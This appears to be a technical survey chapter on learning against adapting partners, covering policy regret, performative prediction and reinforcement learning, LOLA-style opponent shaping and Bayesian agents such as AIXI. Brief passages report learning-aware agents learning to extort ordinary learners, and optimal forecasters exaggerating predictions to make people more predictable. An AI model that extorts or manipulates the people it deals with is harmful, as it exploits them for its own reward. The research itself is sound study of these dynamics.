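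Exploring infinitely often, as the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires, causes the failure against this partner, because the first exploratory defection reduces the agent's reward by 2 per round forever. Exploring much less reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. For example, an agent that defects at random with probability 1/t² in each round t from the second onwards will explore only finitely many times, but still has a one-in-two chance of defecting at least once.

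An agent that never defects would be safe with this partner, but it would do badly with one that cooperates unconditionally, because defecting against that partner would earn 5 per round instead of 3. The two partners behave identically until the agent defects, so the agent has to risk defecting to find out which one it has.

Every learning rule has linear policy regret against at least one of these two partners. If the probability that the agent defects at some point in the first half of the run, given that its partner has cooperated so far, is at least one half, its expected policy regret against the unforgiving partner is at least T/2 − 2. If that probability is less than one half, its expected policy regret against the unconditional cooperator is at least T/2.

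Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive opponent with unbounded memory, meaning memory with no limit on how far back it reaches.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extended this result to Markov games. The opponent chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the agent's policy for that episode, and may also take the agent's earlier policies into account. In the proof, the opponent considers only the agent's policy in the first episode. If that was the policy the agent was most likely to start with, the opponent plays an unhelpful policy for the rest of the run. The agent cannot go back and start differently, so its policy regret is linear, although its external regret is zero.

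### Opponents that forget

If the opponent's memory covers only a fixed number of rounds, an agent can recover from its mistakes. Arora and colleagues give a general method for turning a bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. The agent repeats each choice for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, and judges the choice by its total reward over the block.

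Blocks of ten rounds make tit-for-tat's reaction easy to see. A block of cooperation earns 30 if the previous block was also cooperative, and 27 if it was not. A block of defection earns 14 after cooperation and 10 after defection. Cooperating looks better whatever the previous block was, whereas the memoryless Q-learner, which judged each round separately, always ranked defecting higher. However, the agent makes only 100 decisions in 1,000 rounds. As Nguyen-Tang and Arora recount, Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that policy regret in bandit problems can be forced to grow as fast as T^(2/3), compared with √T for an ordinary bandit with fixed rewards.

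Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that in a Markov game, even an opponent with no memory can be too hard to learn against if its policies may follow one another in any order. If the opponent switches among L policies, the agent's policy regret over T episodes can be at least of order √(T (SA/L)^L), where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. With 20 states, 4 actions and 20 policies, the agent would need about a trillion episodes before this bound allowed a small average regret. Learning is hard because the agent does not know which policy it is facing in each episode. The opponent does not react to the agent, so its policy changes are exogenous drift. Variation budgets rule out this case by limiting the total change.

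Nguyen-Tang and Arora then fix the response rule as well, so that the opponent always answers the same policy in the same way and remembers nothing from earlier episodes. Policy regret can still grow in proportion to the number of policies available to the agent, up to order T. In their example, the opponent helps the agent only if it uses one particular policy. Even an almost identical policy gets no help, so the agent can only try its policies one after another. With two actions, five states and episodes of four steps, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. Seeing the opponent's full policy after each episode would not help, because the response to one policy gives no information about the response to the next.

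### Consistent responses

The password example depends on an opponent that treats similar policies completely differently. Nguyen-Tang and Arora rule this out with a consistency condition. Suppose two of the agent's policies prescribe the same behaviour in state s at step h. A consistent opponent must then also behave the same way against both of them in that state at that step, however much the policies differ elsewhere. (If the opponent remembers several episodes, the condition applies to sequences of policies.)

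This condition greatly reduces what the agent has to learn. In the example with a million policies, there are 5 states, 4 steps and 2 actions, so the agent needs to learn only 40 responses. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that policy regret is then at most of order

H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, B is the number of the opponent's actions, and logarithmic factors are left out. Regret grows with the square root of T, as it does in an ordinary MDP.

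A square-root regret bound also holds for opponents that remember several episodes. The agent must know the maximum length of that memory and switch policies rarely, because the opponent keeps reacting to the old policy for some time after each switch. The bound is weaker if some situations are unlikely to arise. The algorithms search through all of the agent's policies, so they are impractical except in very small problems.

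If the opponent is slightly inconsistent, so that the probabilities of its responses to matching behaviour can differ by a factor of up to e^ζ, the regret bound gains a term of order ζT. The agent may then keep losing an amount of order ζ in every episode.

A self-interested opponent that looks ahead will often violate the consistency condition, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that the condition is natural for self-interested opponents because they gain nothing by responding arbitrarily. Suppose the opponent chooses in the first step whether to lend the agent money, and the agent chooses in the second whether to repay. A policy that repays and one that does not are identical in the first step, so a consistent opponent must treat them the same way in that step. But a sensible lender would lend only to an agent that will repay. Consistency therefore excludes any opponent whose present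 behaviour depends on what it expects the agent to do later, including one that acts on trust.

### Benchmarks that nobody could have followed

High regret can result from a benchmark that includes too many policies rather than from bad behavior by the agent, as Liu and colleagues show with a one-state game. In each episode, two players choose between two actions H times, and the agent earns 1 if their last actions match. The opponent picks all of its moves at random beforehand, so no agent can expect to win more than half of the time.

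With hindsight, however, one can write a policy that almost always wins. It identifies the episode from the opponent's first H − 1 moves, then plays the winning action for that episode. With 31 moves per episode and a million episodes, hardly any two episodes begin with the same 30 moves, so this policy wins about half a million more episodes than any real agent. Liu and colleagues prove that regret against such history-dependent policies is linear until the number of episodes is of order 2ᴴ, even if the opponent reveals its policy after every episode.

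This is external regret, and the opponent in the example ignores the agent. Liu and colleagues' algorithm achieves regret of order √K over K episodes if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode and the benchmark includes only policies that choose an action from the current state and time step.

### A partner that changes slowly

*Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) limits how fast the other agent's behavior can change, whatever the cause. The two agents share a reward, and one adapts in an unknown way, like a driver whose habits change as they get used to an autopilot. The learning agent knows the rules of the MDP and sees its partner's full policy after each episode.

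Between one episode and the next, the partner's action probabilities in any state may change by a total of at most order T^(−α), where α is positive. The learning agent's regret is then of order

T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4)

Over 10,000 episodes with α = 1, the partner may change by about 0.0001 per episode, and the regret is about 0.02 per episode. With α = ½, the partner may change by 0.01 per episode, and the regret rises to about 0.14. These figures omit constants that grow with the sixth power of the mixing time, which measures how long the process takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. With α = 0, the partner can change by a fixed amount every episode, and sublinear regret would require efficiently solving a problem that computer scientists widely believe has no efficient solution.

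The agent achieves its bound by using only recent episodes. Restarting it at regular intervals would be enough, but its behaviour could then change abruptly, and Radanovic and colleagues point out that a person might respond badly to that. They therefore average over windows of many different lengths so that the agent's policy changes gradually.

The partner in this model may react to the agent if it does so slowly, but the theorem bounds external regret, which does not count the reaction. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma starts by always cooperating. It lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.001 whenever the agent defects, and raises it by the same amount, up to 1, whenever the agent cooperates. An agent that always defects has zero external regret. Over the first 1,000 rounds it earns 3,002, slightly more than the 3,000 it would have earned by cooperating. By then the partner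 has stopped cooperating, and from then on the agent earns 2 less per round than if it had always cooperated, a loss that is harder to anticipate because the partner reacts slowly.

Radanovic and colleagues acknowledge that regret can be less useful when the partner adapts, so they add a condition called smoothness. It requires the agent's half of the best joint plan to earn a reasonable reward even when the partner does something else. Two numbers, λ and μ, measure how well this condition holds, and low external regret then guarantees nearly λ / (1 + μ) of the best joint return in the long run. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, the agent's half of the plan earns nothing if the partner picks the other action. This forces λ to zero, and the guaranteed share with it, so the condition is most useful when the agents depend little on each other.

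### Whether people meet the conditions

None of these papers tests its assumptions on people, and several of the assumptions look doubtful. Bounded memory, for example, is more plausible for minor matters, such as whether a car gave way at a junction last week, than for a serious breach of trust. People can remember such a breach for years, and others can learn of it from reviews and written records.

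A fixed response rule is also hard to defend over the time the theorems require. In the small example with 40 responses, Nguyen-Tang and Arora's bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after more than 5,000 episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At one episode a day, that takes about 14 years, and few people would respond the same way for that long.

The limit on how fast behaviour can change suits people with settled routines better than people who are learning something new. Radanovic and colleagues' driver probably changes most in the first few weeks, and their limit applies to the largest change between any two episodes, so those weeks would determine the bound for the whole run. One accident or news story could also change a driver's behaviour overnight. Wei and Luo's bound handles a few abrupt changes well, but only if the agent did not cause them.

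Another obstacle is that an agent rarely sees anyone's full policy, because it observes only what people do in the situations that arise.

The assumptions are most plausible when an agent deals briefly with many strangers, as a shop or a traffic system does. A shop that offends an unforgiving customer then loses that one customer instead of all its future income, and it can learn how people respond to each policy by trying each one on a different group for long enough. This works only as long as the groups do not tell each other how they were treated.

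## Planning for how others will respond

The methods that keep policy regret low learn how others respond by trying policies. An agent with a model of those responses can plan instead. The model takes a policy and returns the environment the agent will face once the others have adjusted to that policy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies such models for algorithms that make predictions. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When this changes the bank's data, the usual remedy is to retrain the algorithm, but the retrained algorithm changes the data again.

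### Stable and optimal policies

Let M(π) be the environment that results when the agent deploys policy π, and let V(π′, M(π)) be the value of following π′ in that environment. Two different policies then have a claim to be the best:

π is performatively stable if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every policy π′

π is performatively optimal if V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π′)) for every policy π′

A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, so retraining doesn't change it. An optimal policy earns the most reward once the environment has reacted to it. Policy regret uses this optimal policy as its benchmark.

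For example, a seller might charge a price p and sell A − p units, where A measures how much customers want the product. High prices drive customers to look for alternatives, so A settles at 10 − p. The seller earns p(A − p), so if it treats A as fixed, it maximizes revenue by charging A/2. It starts with A at 10 and charges 5. A then falls to 5, so the seller cuts its price to 2.5. A rises to 7.5 and the seller raises its price to 3.75. This continues until the price settles at 3.33, with revenue of 11.1.

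If the seller allowed for the reaction, it would maximize p(10 − 2p), charge 2.5 and earn 12.5. But a seller that keeps retraining will abandon this price even if it starts there. At 2.5, A is 7.5, so the seller would estimate from its data that a price of 3.75 would raise revenue to 14.1. Revenue would rise to that level at first, then fall to 9.4 once customers reacted.

If customers react three times as strongly, so that A = 10 − 3p, retraining no longer settles on a price. It would still leave a price of 2 unchanged, but a seller that starts at 2.1 moves to 1.85, then 2.23, then 1.66, and within ten changes is alternating between charging 5 and charging nothing.

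| Customers' reaction | Stable price | Revenue | Optimal price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A = 10 − p** | 3.33 | 11.1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| **A = 10 − 3p** | 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < c / β

Here ε limits how far the data move when the algorithm's parameters change by one unit. The curvature c (γ in the paper) measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/c. If this factor is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and Banach's theorem applies as it does to value iteration.

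In the pricing example, the loss is the negative of revenue, p² − Ap, and its slope is 2p − A. The curvature is 2, the slope changes by 1 for each unit of A, and A changes by 1 for each unit of price. The factor is therefore ½, and each price is half as far from 3.33 as the one before. With the stronger reaction the factor is 1.5, so the error grows. (The published theorem also requires β to limit how fast the slope changes with the price, which makes β equal to 2 and means that the first example just misses the condition. The proof needs only the smaller number.)

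The condition cannot be relaxed in general. Perdomo and colleagues give examples where retraining never converges because ε is too large. They also show that if the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to converge, however weakly the data respond to the model.

Under similar assumptions, they prove that a stable point and an optimal point are at most 2Lε/c apart, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. The two points are therefore close when reactions are weak. In the first pricing example, the actual gap is 0.83, but the bound is 5, which is uninformative because all sensible prices lie between 0 and 5.

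An optimal forecast can also be deliberately inaccurate. In another of their examples, the probability of an outcome moves slightly towards the algorithm's forecast. With a bias of 0.2 and a reaction strength of 0.1, the stable algorithm correctly forecasts 72.2% for one group. The optimal algorithm forecasts 75%, but the outcome occurs 72.5% of the time. The exaggeration lowers its average error by making people more predictable.

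### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended these ideas to MDPs whose transition and reward functions both depend on the deployed policy. Even with a single state, a stable policy can be worse than an optimal one. Suppose the agent takes action *a* with probability θ and action *b* otherwise, and the rewards are 0.5 − 0.2θ for *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ for *b*. Whenever θ is above zero, *b* has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes *b* and receives 0.5 per step. But taking *a* more often raises the reward for *b*, so the optimal policy takes *a* with probability 0.25 and receives an average of 0.525 per step.

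Retraining is harder to control in an MDP because a tiny change in the rewards can completely change the best policy. For example, suppose an agent sends a share θ of its vans down one road and the rest down another. The first road earns 0.5 − 0.1(θ − 0.5) and the second earns 0.5 + 0.1(θ − 0.5), so whichever road carries more vans is slightly worse. An agent that retrains on the current rewards sends every van down the better road, finds that it has become the worse one, and switches them all to the other. The switching would continue forever even if congestion had a much weaker effect, because the total reward the agent maximizes each time it retrains is linear in θ.

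A regularizer adds the missing curvature. In this example, the agent could subtract a penalty of (λ/2)(θ² + (1 − θ)²), which is smallest when it splits the vans evenly. With λ = 0.2, an agent that starts with 90% of its vans on the first road moves to 30%, then 60%, then 45%, and settles at 50%. Mandal and colleagues apply the same kind of penalty to the occupancy measure, which is the discounted number of times the agent expects to take each action in each state. They prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalized problem if

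λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor again, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions react to the occupancy measure.

To meet this requirement with 10 states, 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be almost 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, but every policy would incur a penalty of over 2.4 million. The agent would therefore choose its policy almost entirely to spread out its visits.

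Much less regularization was enough in their experiments. An agent steers an actor across a grid towards a goal, with a penalty of 0.01 for most moves but 0.5 for some cells. Other agents can overrule its direction by majority vote, with a penalty of 0.05 for each one that intervenes. Together they act like a single second agent, which adjusts to the first agent's policy whenever that policy changes. At low values of a sharpness parameter, the second agent often picks inferior actions, and at high values it nearly always picks the best one. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge at a sharpness of 200. At a sharpness of 10 it converged, but only if λ was large enough.

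Retraining works worst when a neighbour responds almost perfectly, because a small change in the agent's policy can then flip the neighbour's choice. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of smooth responses and lets the agent draw a policy at random before each episode. A suitable mixture of policies can then always be made locally stable, which means roughly that no change of policy looks worthwhile given the states the agent already visits. Full stability may still be impossible. In one of Mandal's examples, every mixture produces environments in which some single policy would do clearly better than the mixture. The local stability result also assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each episode, but people who remember earlier episodes may respond to the mixture as a whole.

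### Gradual responses

People often take time to adjust to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by making each round's environment depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. If the agent kept one policy forever, the environment would approach a limit that does not depend on where it started, so the model cannot represent a partner that never forgives a defection.

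An agent that retrains after every round learns from people who are still adjusting to its last change. Rank and colleagues compare this with waiting several rounds before each update and then using only the latest data. This second approach needs less regularization when the environment reacts weakly to the current policy, but it discards most of the data. Their own method also waits, but it uses data from every round since the last update and gives recent rounds more weight. In a version of the grid experiment where the second agent adapts slowly, their method settled fastest over about 12,000 rounds. They measured settling by each run's distance from its own final behaviour, so the comparison does not show how much reward the agents earned.

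Waiting longer between updates can make the outcome worse. Suppose A still settles at 10 − 3p in the pricing example, but customers move only 30% of the way there in each period. A seller that changes its price every period charges 5, 2.75, 2.19 and 2.05, and settles at the stable price of 2. If it waited for customers to finish adjusting before each change, its price would again alternate between 5 and 0. Rank and colleagues' theorems exclude this case by requiring enough regularization for retraining to converge after a full adjustment.

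An environment can both react to the agent and drift for reasons unrelated to it. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers this case, in which the stable and optimal points move over time. Retraining on recent data works if the drift is mild, but not if it is unpredictable.

### Aiming for the optimal policy

Retraining can find only stable policies, because it always evaluates a new policy in the environment that the old one produced. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, instead evaluate each policy in the environment it produces. Their algorithm changes the current policy slightly in a random direction, deploys it, and measures its value after the environment has reacted, then does the same in the opposite direction. It averages the differences over many directions to estimate the slope of performative value,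 and updates the policy to increase that value.

This method provably reaches a nearly optimal policy in a number of evaluations that grows polynomially with the accuracy required. The proof assumes that the environment reacts smoothly and that the regularizer is strong enough to outweigh the reaction. The regularizer is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions more randomly.

Chen and Huang compared their algorithm with retraining in a simulation with 5 states and 4 actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Choosing uniformly at random gives a reward of 0.25 per step, and always taking the same action gives 1. Both methods started from the uniform policy. Retraining never left it, because all four actions give the same reward under that policy and the entropy bonus favours randomness. Their algorithm found much better policies.

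The starting point was nearly the worst possible for retraining, and the test also falls outside Chen and Huang's guarantee. When the guarantee applies, every policy with zero slope is optimal. In this test, the slope is zero at the uniform policy, which is worth 18.9 including the bonus, but always taking the same action is worth 20.

The method also needs many trials. The experiment used 401 updates with 1,000 directions each, or about 800,000 policy evaluations. That many is manageable in a simulation, but with real people, each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for everyone to adjust to it. At one evaluation per day, the experiment would take about 2,200 years. An agent can avoid most of these trials only if it has some idea why people respond as they do.

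### Leaders and followers

Economists have long studied leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, in which the leader commits to a policy and the follower observes it and chooses its best reply. Perdomo and colleagues point out that the leader's best commitment in such a game is the performatively optimal policy.

Suppose two firms with no costs each decide how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. Each firm's best reply to an output of q is (12 − q)/2. In equilibrium both produce 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If the first firm can commit in advance, it should produce 6. The second firm then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

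The leader has an advantage only if it cannot change its output later. Once the follower has decided to produce 3, the leader could earn more, 20.25, by cutting its output to 4.5. A follower that expected this would produce more than 3. The leader therefore needs something that binds it, such as a contract, a published program or a factory that is expensive to resize.

A leader in a two-player game earns at least as much as in any equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because the leader can always commit to its own part of that equilibrium. However, Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in Markov games, so no efficient general method is known. The leader must also know what the follower wants, and the follower must be able to work out its best reply immediately.

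### Anticipating a neighbour that learns

Most neighbours adjust step by step instead of jumping to a best reply. An ordinary gradient learner treats the neighbour's policy as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds a term for how the agent's policy affects the neighbour's next learning step.

If each agent's policy is a single number, x for the agent and y for the neighbour, the agent changes x in proportion to

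∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y) · (∂V₁/∂y)

where V₁ and V₂ are their values and η is the neighbour's learning rate. The middle factor measures how a change in x alters the direction in which the neighbour learns. The last factor measures how much the agent gains when y rises.

In the stag hunt, let x and y be the probabilities that the agent and its partner hunt stag. The ordinary gradient is 4y − 3, and LOLA adds a term of 16ηx. When both hunt stag half the time, the ordinary gradient is −1, so ordinary learners move towards hunting hare. With η = 0.2, the added term is 1.6, which outweighs the −1, so LOLA moves towards stag. If both agents use LOLA with steps of 0.2, both always hunt stag after three updates.

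With an ordinary learner as its partner, LOLA fails in this example. Its probability of hunting stag rises to about 0.66, but the partner meanwhile moves towards hare, and after six updates both always hunt hare. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, which is not enough to make hunting stag alone worthwhile. If the agent hunted stag every time, the partner would be doing the same after three updates. The agent would earn 2 at first and 2.8 after one update, less than the 3 from hunting hare. It would then earn 3.6 after the second update and 4 from the third onwards.

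Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where both players receive −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The policies depended on both players' last moves, so an agent could reward its partner for cooperating. Ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from play. This result depends on memory. A player that defects alone gets 0 and the other gets −3, so in any single round defecting gains a player exactly 1, whatever the other does. Without memory, the agent's policy therefore has no effect on what its partner learns, so LOLA's extra term is zero and both players learn to defect.

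Kim, Riemer and colleagues addressed LOLA's short horizon in 2022 with a method called FURTHER. They treat the other agents' policies, and the rules by which those policies change, as part of the state, much as one can add a neighbour's memory to the state of an MDP. The agent then maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which depends on the behaviour the others eventually learn. In the stag hunt, this objective favours hunting stag from the start, because the long-run average is 4 instead of 3. The agent infers the others' policies from their behaviour. Kim and colleagues report better long-run results than earlier methods on several tasks, including a battle between two teams of 25 agents.

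A long-run average gives no weight to temporary losses. An agent that does badly for a million rounds and well from then on scores the same as one that does well immediately, so the objective is suitable when partners learn quickly or the agent will deal with them for a very long time.

### When every agent tries to lead

An agent gains from leading because another agent follows. If both firms in the output example commit to the leader's output of 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

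Learners that anticipate each other can have a milder version of this problem. In the same game, a LOLA firm with η = 0.5 facing an ordinary gradient learner ends up producing 6 while the other produces 3, the leader-follower outcome. But two LOLA firms each produce 4.8 and earn 11.5, whereas two ordinary learners would each earn 16. Each LOLA firm produces more because it expects the other to produce less in response. In 2019, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues called this behaviour "arrogant" and proposed a variant that reduces the extra term when it would prevent the learners from converging.

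The problem does not arise if no agent tries to lead. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) studied several independent learners in a potential game whose rules react to their joint policy. In a performatively stable equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own policy if the rules stay fixed. They show that common gradient methods get close to such an equilibrium if the rules react smoothly. They also prove an upper bound on how much an agent could gain by switching policies when the rules react to the switch. With 25 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, that bound is 4.6 out of a maximum value of 10, so an agent might still gain a lot by planning ahead.

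More recent work suggests that attempts to lead can end in cooperation. In 2025, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues published a learning-aware policy gradient method that treats a long series of games as a single episode, during which the other player keeps learning. The agent sees the whole series, so it can learn which of its actions teach the other player to behave better. Unlike LOLA, this method does not need second derivatives or the other player's parameters.

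A learning-aware agent learns to extort an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It defects often enough to earn more than its partner, but cooperates often enough that the partner still does better by cooperating. When two learning-aware agents meet, each tries to extort the other, which pushes both towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that they needed to train agents with a mixture of ordinary and learning-aware partners. Agents learned to shape others' behaviour by playing the ordinary partners, while the learning-aware partners made extortion unprofitable.

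In 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues obtained a similar result without building in any model of how others learn. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a varied set of partners. To do well, an agent had to work out from the first few rounds what kind of partner it had and adapt within the same game, without changing its weights. Adapting this way made the agents open to extortion, because a partner could teach them to give in. As each agent learned to exploit the other's adaptation, both moved towards cooperation.

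These results come from small games in which the experimenters chose the training partners, and that choice affects what an agent learns. An agent that has trained only with ordinary learners will have learned to extort them, and nothing in its own reward would discourage this.

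## Bayesian agents that do not assume stationarity

The methods so far all assume limits on the other agent, such as how much it drifts, how far back it remembers or how strongly it reacts. A Bayesian agent needs neither these limits nor stationarity if it predicts from its whole interaction history instead of a current state. However, its prior must give some weight to the environment it is actually in, and such a prior is hard to construct when that environment contains other Bayesian agents.

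### Predicting from whole histories

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealization that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e (an observation and a reward). An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability ν(e | h, a) of the next percept after history h and action a. The rule may depend on all of h, so a neighbour that runs Q-learning for a thousand rounds and then switches to tit-for-tat belongs to a single, fixed environment.

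AIXI considers every computable environment, meaning every one that some computer program could simulate, and gives each a prior weight w(ν). The usual weight is 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, so simple environments get more weight. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average of all their predictions:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a)

The weight w(ν | h) rises when ν predicts a percept better than the average does and falls when ν predicts it worse. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, accounting for what it may learn later.

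Q-learning could not use complete histories as states, because it learns the value of each state from repeated visits and no complete history occurs twice. AIXI can use them because it learns which environment it is in, and every percept is useful evidence about that.

Let μ be the true environment. Since μ is one of the terms in the average, ξ gives any sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. Taking logarithms and averaging over the sequences that μ produces leads to a bound on the total prediction error:

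Σₜ E[Dₜ] ≤ ln(1 / w(μ))

Dₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities at step t, which is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. Because the sum covers the entire future and is bounded, the errors must approach zero. If the shortest program for the environment is 1,000 bits long, the bound is 693. A prediction that gets some event's probability wrong by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the sum, so the agent can expect to make at most about 35,000 such predictions, however long it runs.

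Unlike a variation budget, which grows with the amount of change, this bound grows only with the length of the program needed to describe the neighbour, including its changes. The bound does not limit when the errors occur, so if the program makes the neighbour change in round one million, many of the errors may occur then.

Accurate predictions of percepts lead to accurate estimates of value. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the theorem in this form: if w(μ) is positive and the agent follows any policy π, then with probability 1

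V_μ^π(h) − V_ξ^π(h) → 0

The agent's estimate of π's future reward therefore approaches the true value. The proof does not assume that the environment is stationary or Markovian, or that the agent can return to earlier situations.

### Accurate predictions and poor choices

The theorem covers only the policy that the agent follows. The agent's predictions about what would happen if it acted differently can stay wrong forever, because it never tests them.

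Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma the agent is sure its partner is either an unconditional cooperator or an unforgiving partner, who cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects in every later round. Always cooperating earns 30 with either type. Always defecting earns 50 with the unconditional cooperator but only 14 with the unforgiving partner. The agent therefore does better by cooperating if it gives the unforgiving type a probability above 5/9. If that probability is 60%, the agent cooperates in every round. Both hypotheses then perfectly predict what it sees, so the probability stays at 60%. If the partner is really an unconditional cooperator, the agent forgoes 20 without making a wrong prediction about the next round.

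Leike and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dogmatic prior, which makes an agent almost certain that any departure from a particular policy will lead to zero reward forever. They apply it to matching pennies, with two agents that do not know what game they are in. The first wins when the coins match and repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails. The second wins when they differ and always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing its policy, but their priors prevent them from ever doing so, even though each gives positive weight to its true environment. The first agent therefore wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third.

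### The grain of truth

The condition that w(μ) is positive is called the grain of truth. A single agent in a computable environment can easily meet it by considering all computable environments, as AIXI does, but such an agent is not itself computable.

An agent that can learn to predict every computable opponent must itself be incomputable, as the game of matching pennies shows. If a program could do this, one could write an opponent that runs the program in every round and plays whichever side it assigns the lower probability. That opponent is computable, yet the program never learns to predict it. When two AIXI agents meet, each is therefore in an environment that contains an incomputable agent. Neither agent gives that environment any weight, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

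Having the agents consider a smaller class of environments does not usually help, because a Bayesian agent tends to need more computing power than the environments it considers. Leike and colleagues describe a small exception, a class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set round (or forever) and then defects permanently, but it switches earlier if the other player defects. An agent that believes its partner follows one of these policies always has a best reply that is also in the class, so two such agents have a grain of truth about each other.

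Adding tit-for-tat to the class removes this property. Suppose the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be playing tit-for-tat or to be planning to cooperate once and then defect forever. Its best plan is to defect in round 1, when either partner would cooperate, and to cooperate in round 2. It defects again in round 3, when only tit-for-tat would cooperate, so the partner's move in that round reveals which policy it is following. If the partner is playing tit-for-tat, the agent cooperates from round 4 onwards, and otherwise it keeps defecting. This plan is worth 20.9 on average, compared with 20.7 for the best plan that starts with cooperation. But no policy in the class defects in round 1 and cooperates later, so the partner would have given the agent's behaviour zero probability.

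### Learning to play equilibrium

If players do have a grain of truth, they can learn to play an equilibrium without trying to. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions, and maximizes its expected discounted payoff given its beliefs. The players need not know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, its predictions become accurate, and play eventually resembles that of an approximate equilibrium.

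This result concerns the players' behavior and doesn't guarantee that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' actual strategies. For example, an agent might cooperate forever with an unconditional cooperator because it fears that the other player would never forgive a defection. The agent could earn more by defecting, but the two players behave exactly like two unforgiving players, whose strategies are in equilibrium.

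The weak point is the assumption that players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies actually played. Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) shows that in many repeated games, players whose beliefs are diverse enough will each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003) generalizes the result.

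The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies, where one player (the matcher) wants the coins to match and the other (the mismatcher) wants them to differ. Suppose both players consider the same class of deterministic strategies, and the mismatcher has a best reply in that class. The matcher could then use the same strategy and match every move. The mismatcher would win every round if it could predict the matcher's moves, so it must have failed to predict this strategy. Either the class contains a strategy that the mismatcher cannot learn to predict, or the mismatcher's best reply lies outside the class.

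Both players in matching pennies randomize at equilibrium, but a player who maximizes expected payoff has a reason to randomize only when two actions seem exactly equally good. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, consider games whose payoffs have been shifted by small random amounts, so exact ties have probability zero. Rational players then do not randomize, so an opponent who learns to predict them can exploit them. The opponent's attempt to do so may lead them to change their behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. Foster and Young show that this feedback keeps predictions substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time, and conclude that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other from their actions alone.

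### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues found a large class of policies that has a grain of truth. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query to learn whether some program T, given input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may query the oracle too, so two agents can reason about each other without simulating each other in an endless loop.

The oracle can avoid self-referential contradictions by answering at random. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever the oracle's answer indicates is less likely. The oracle gives each answer with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half of the time. This is consistent because the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals p, which is 1/2 here.

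An agent can use the same device to choose between two actions. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ (value of the first action − value of the second action)

and sets p to ½. Values lie between 0 and 1 here. If one action is better, the oracle has to identify it. If the two are exactly tied, the oracle may answer at random, which is how agents that only maximize reward come to randomize in matching pennies.

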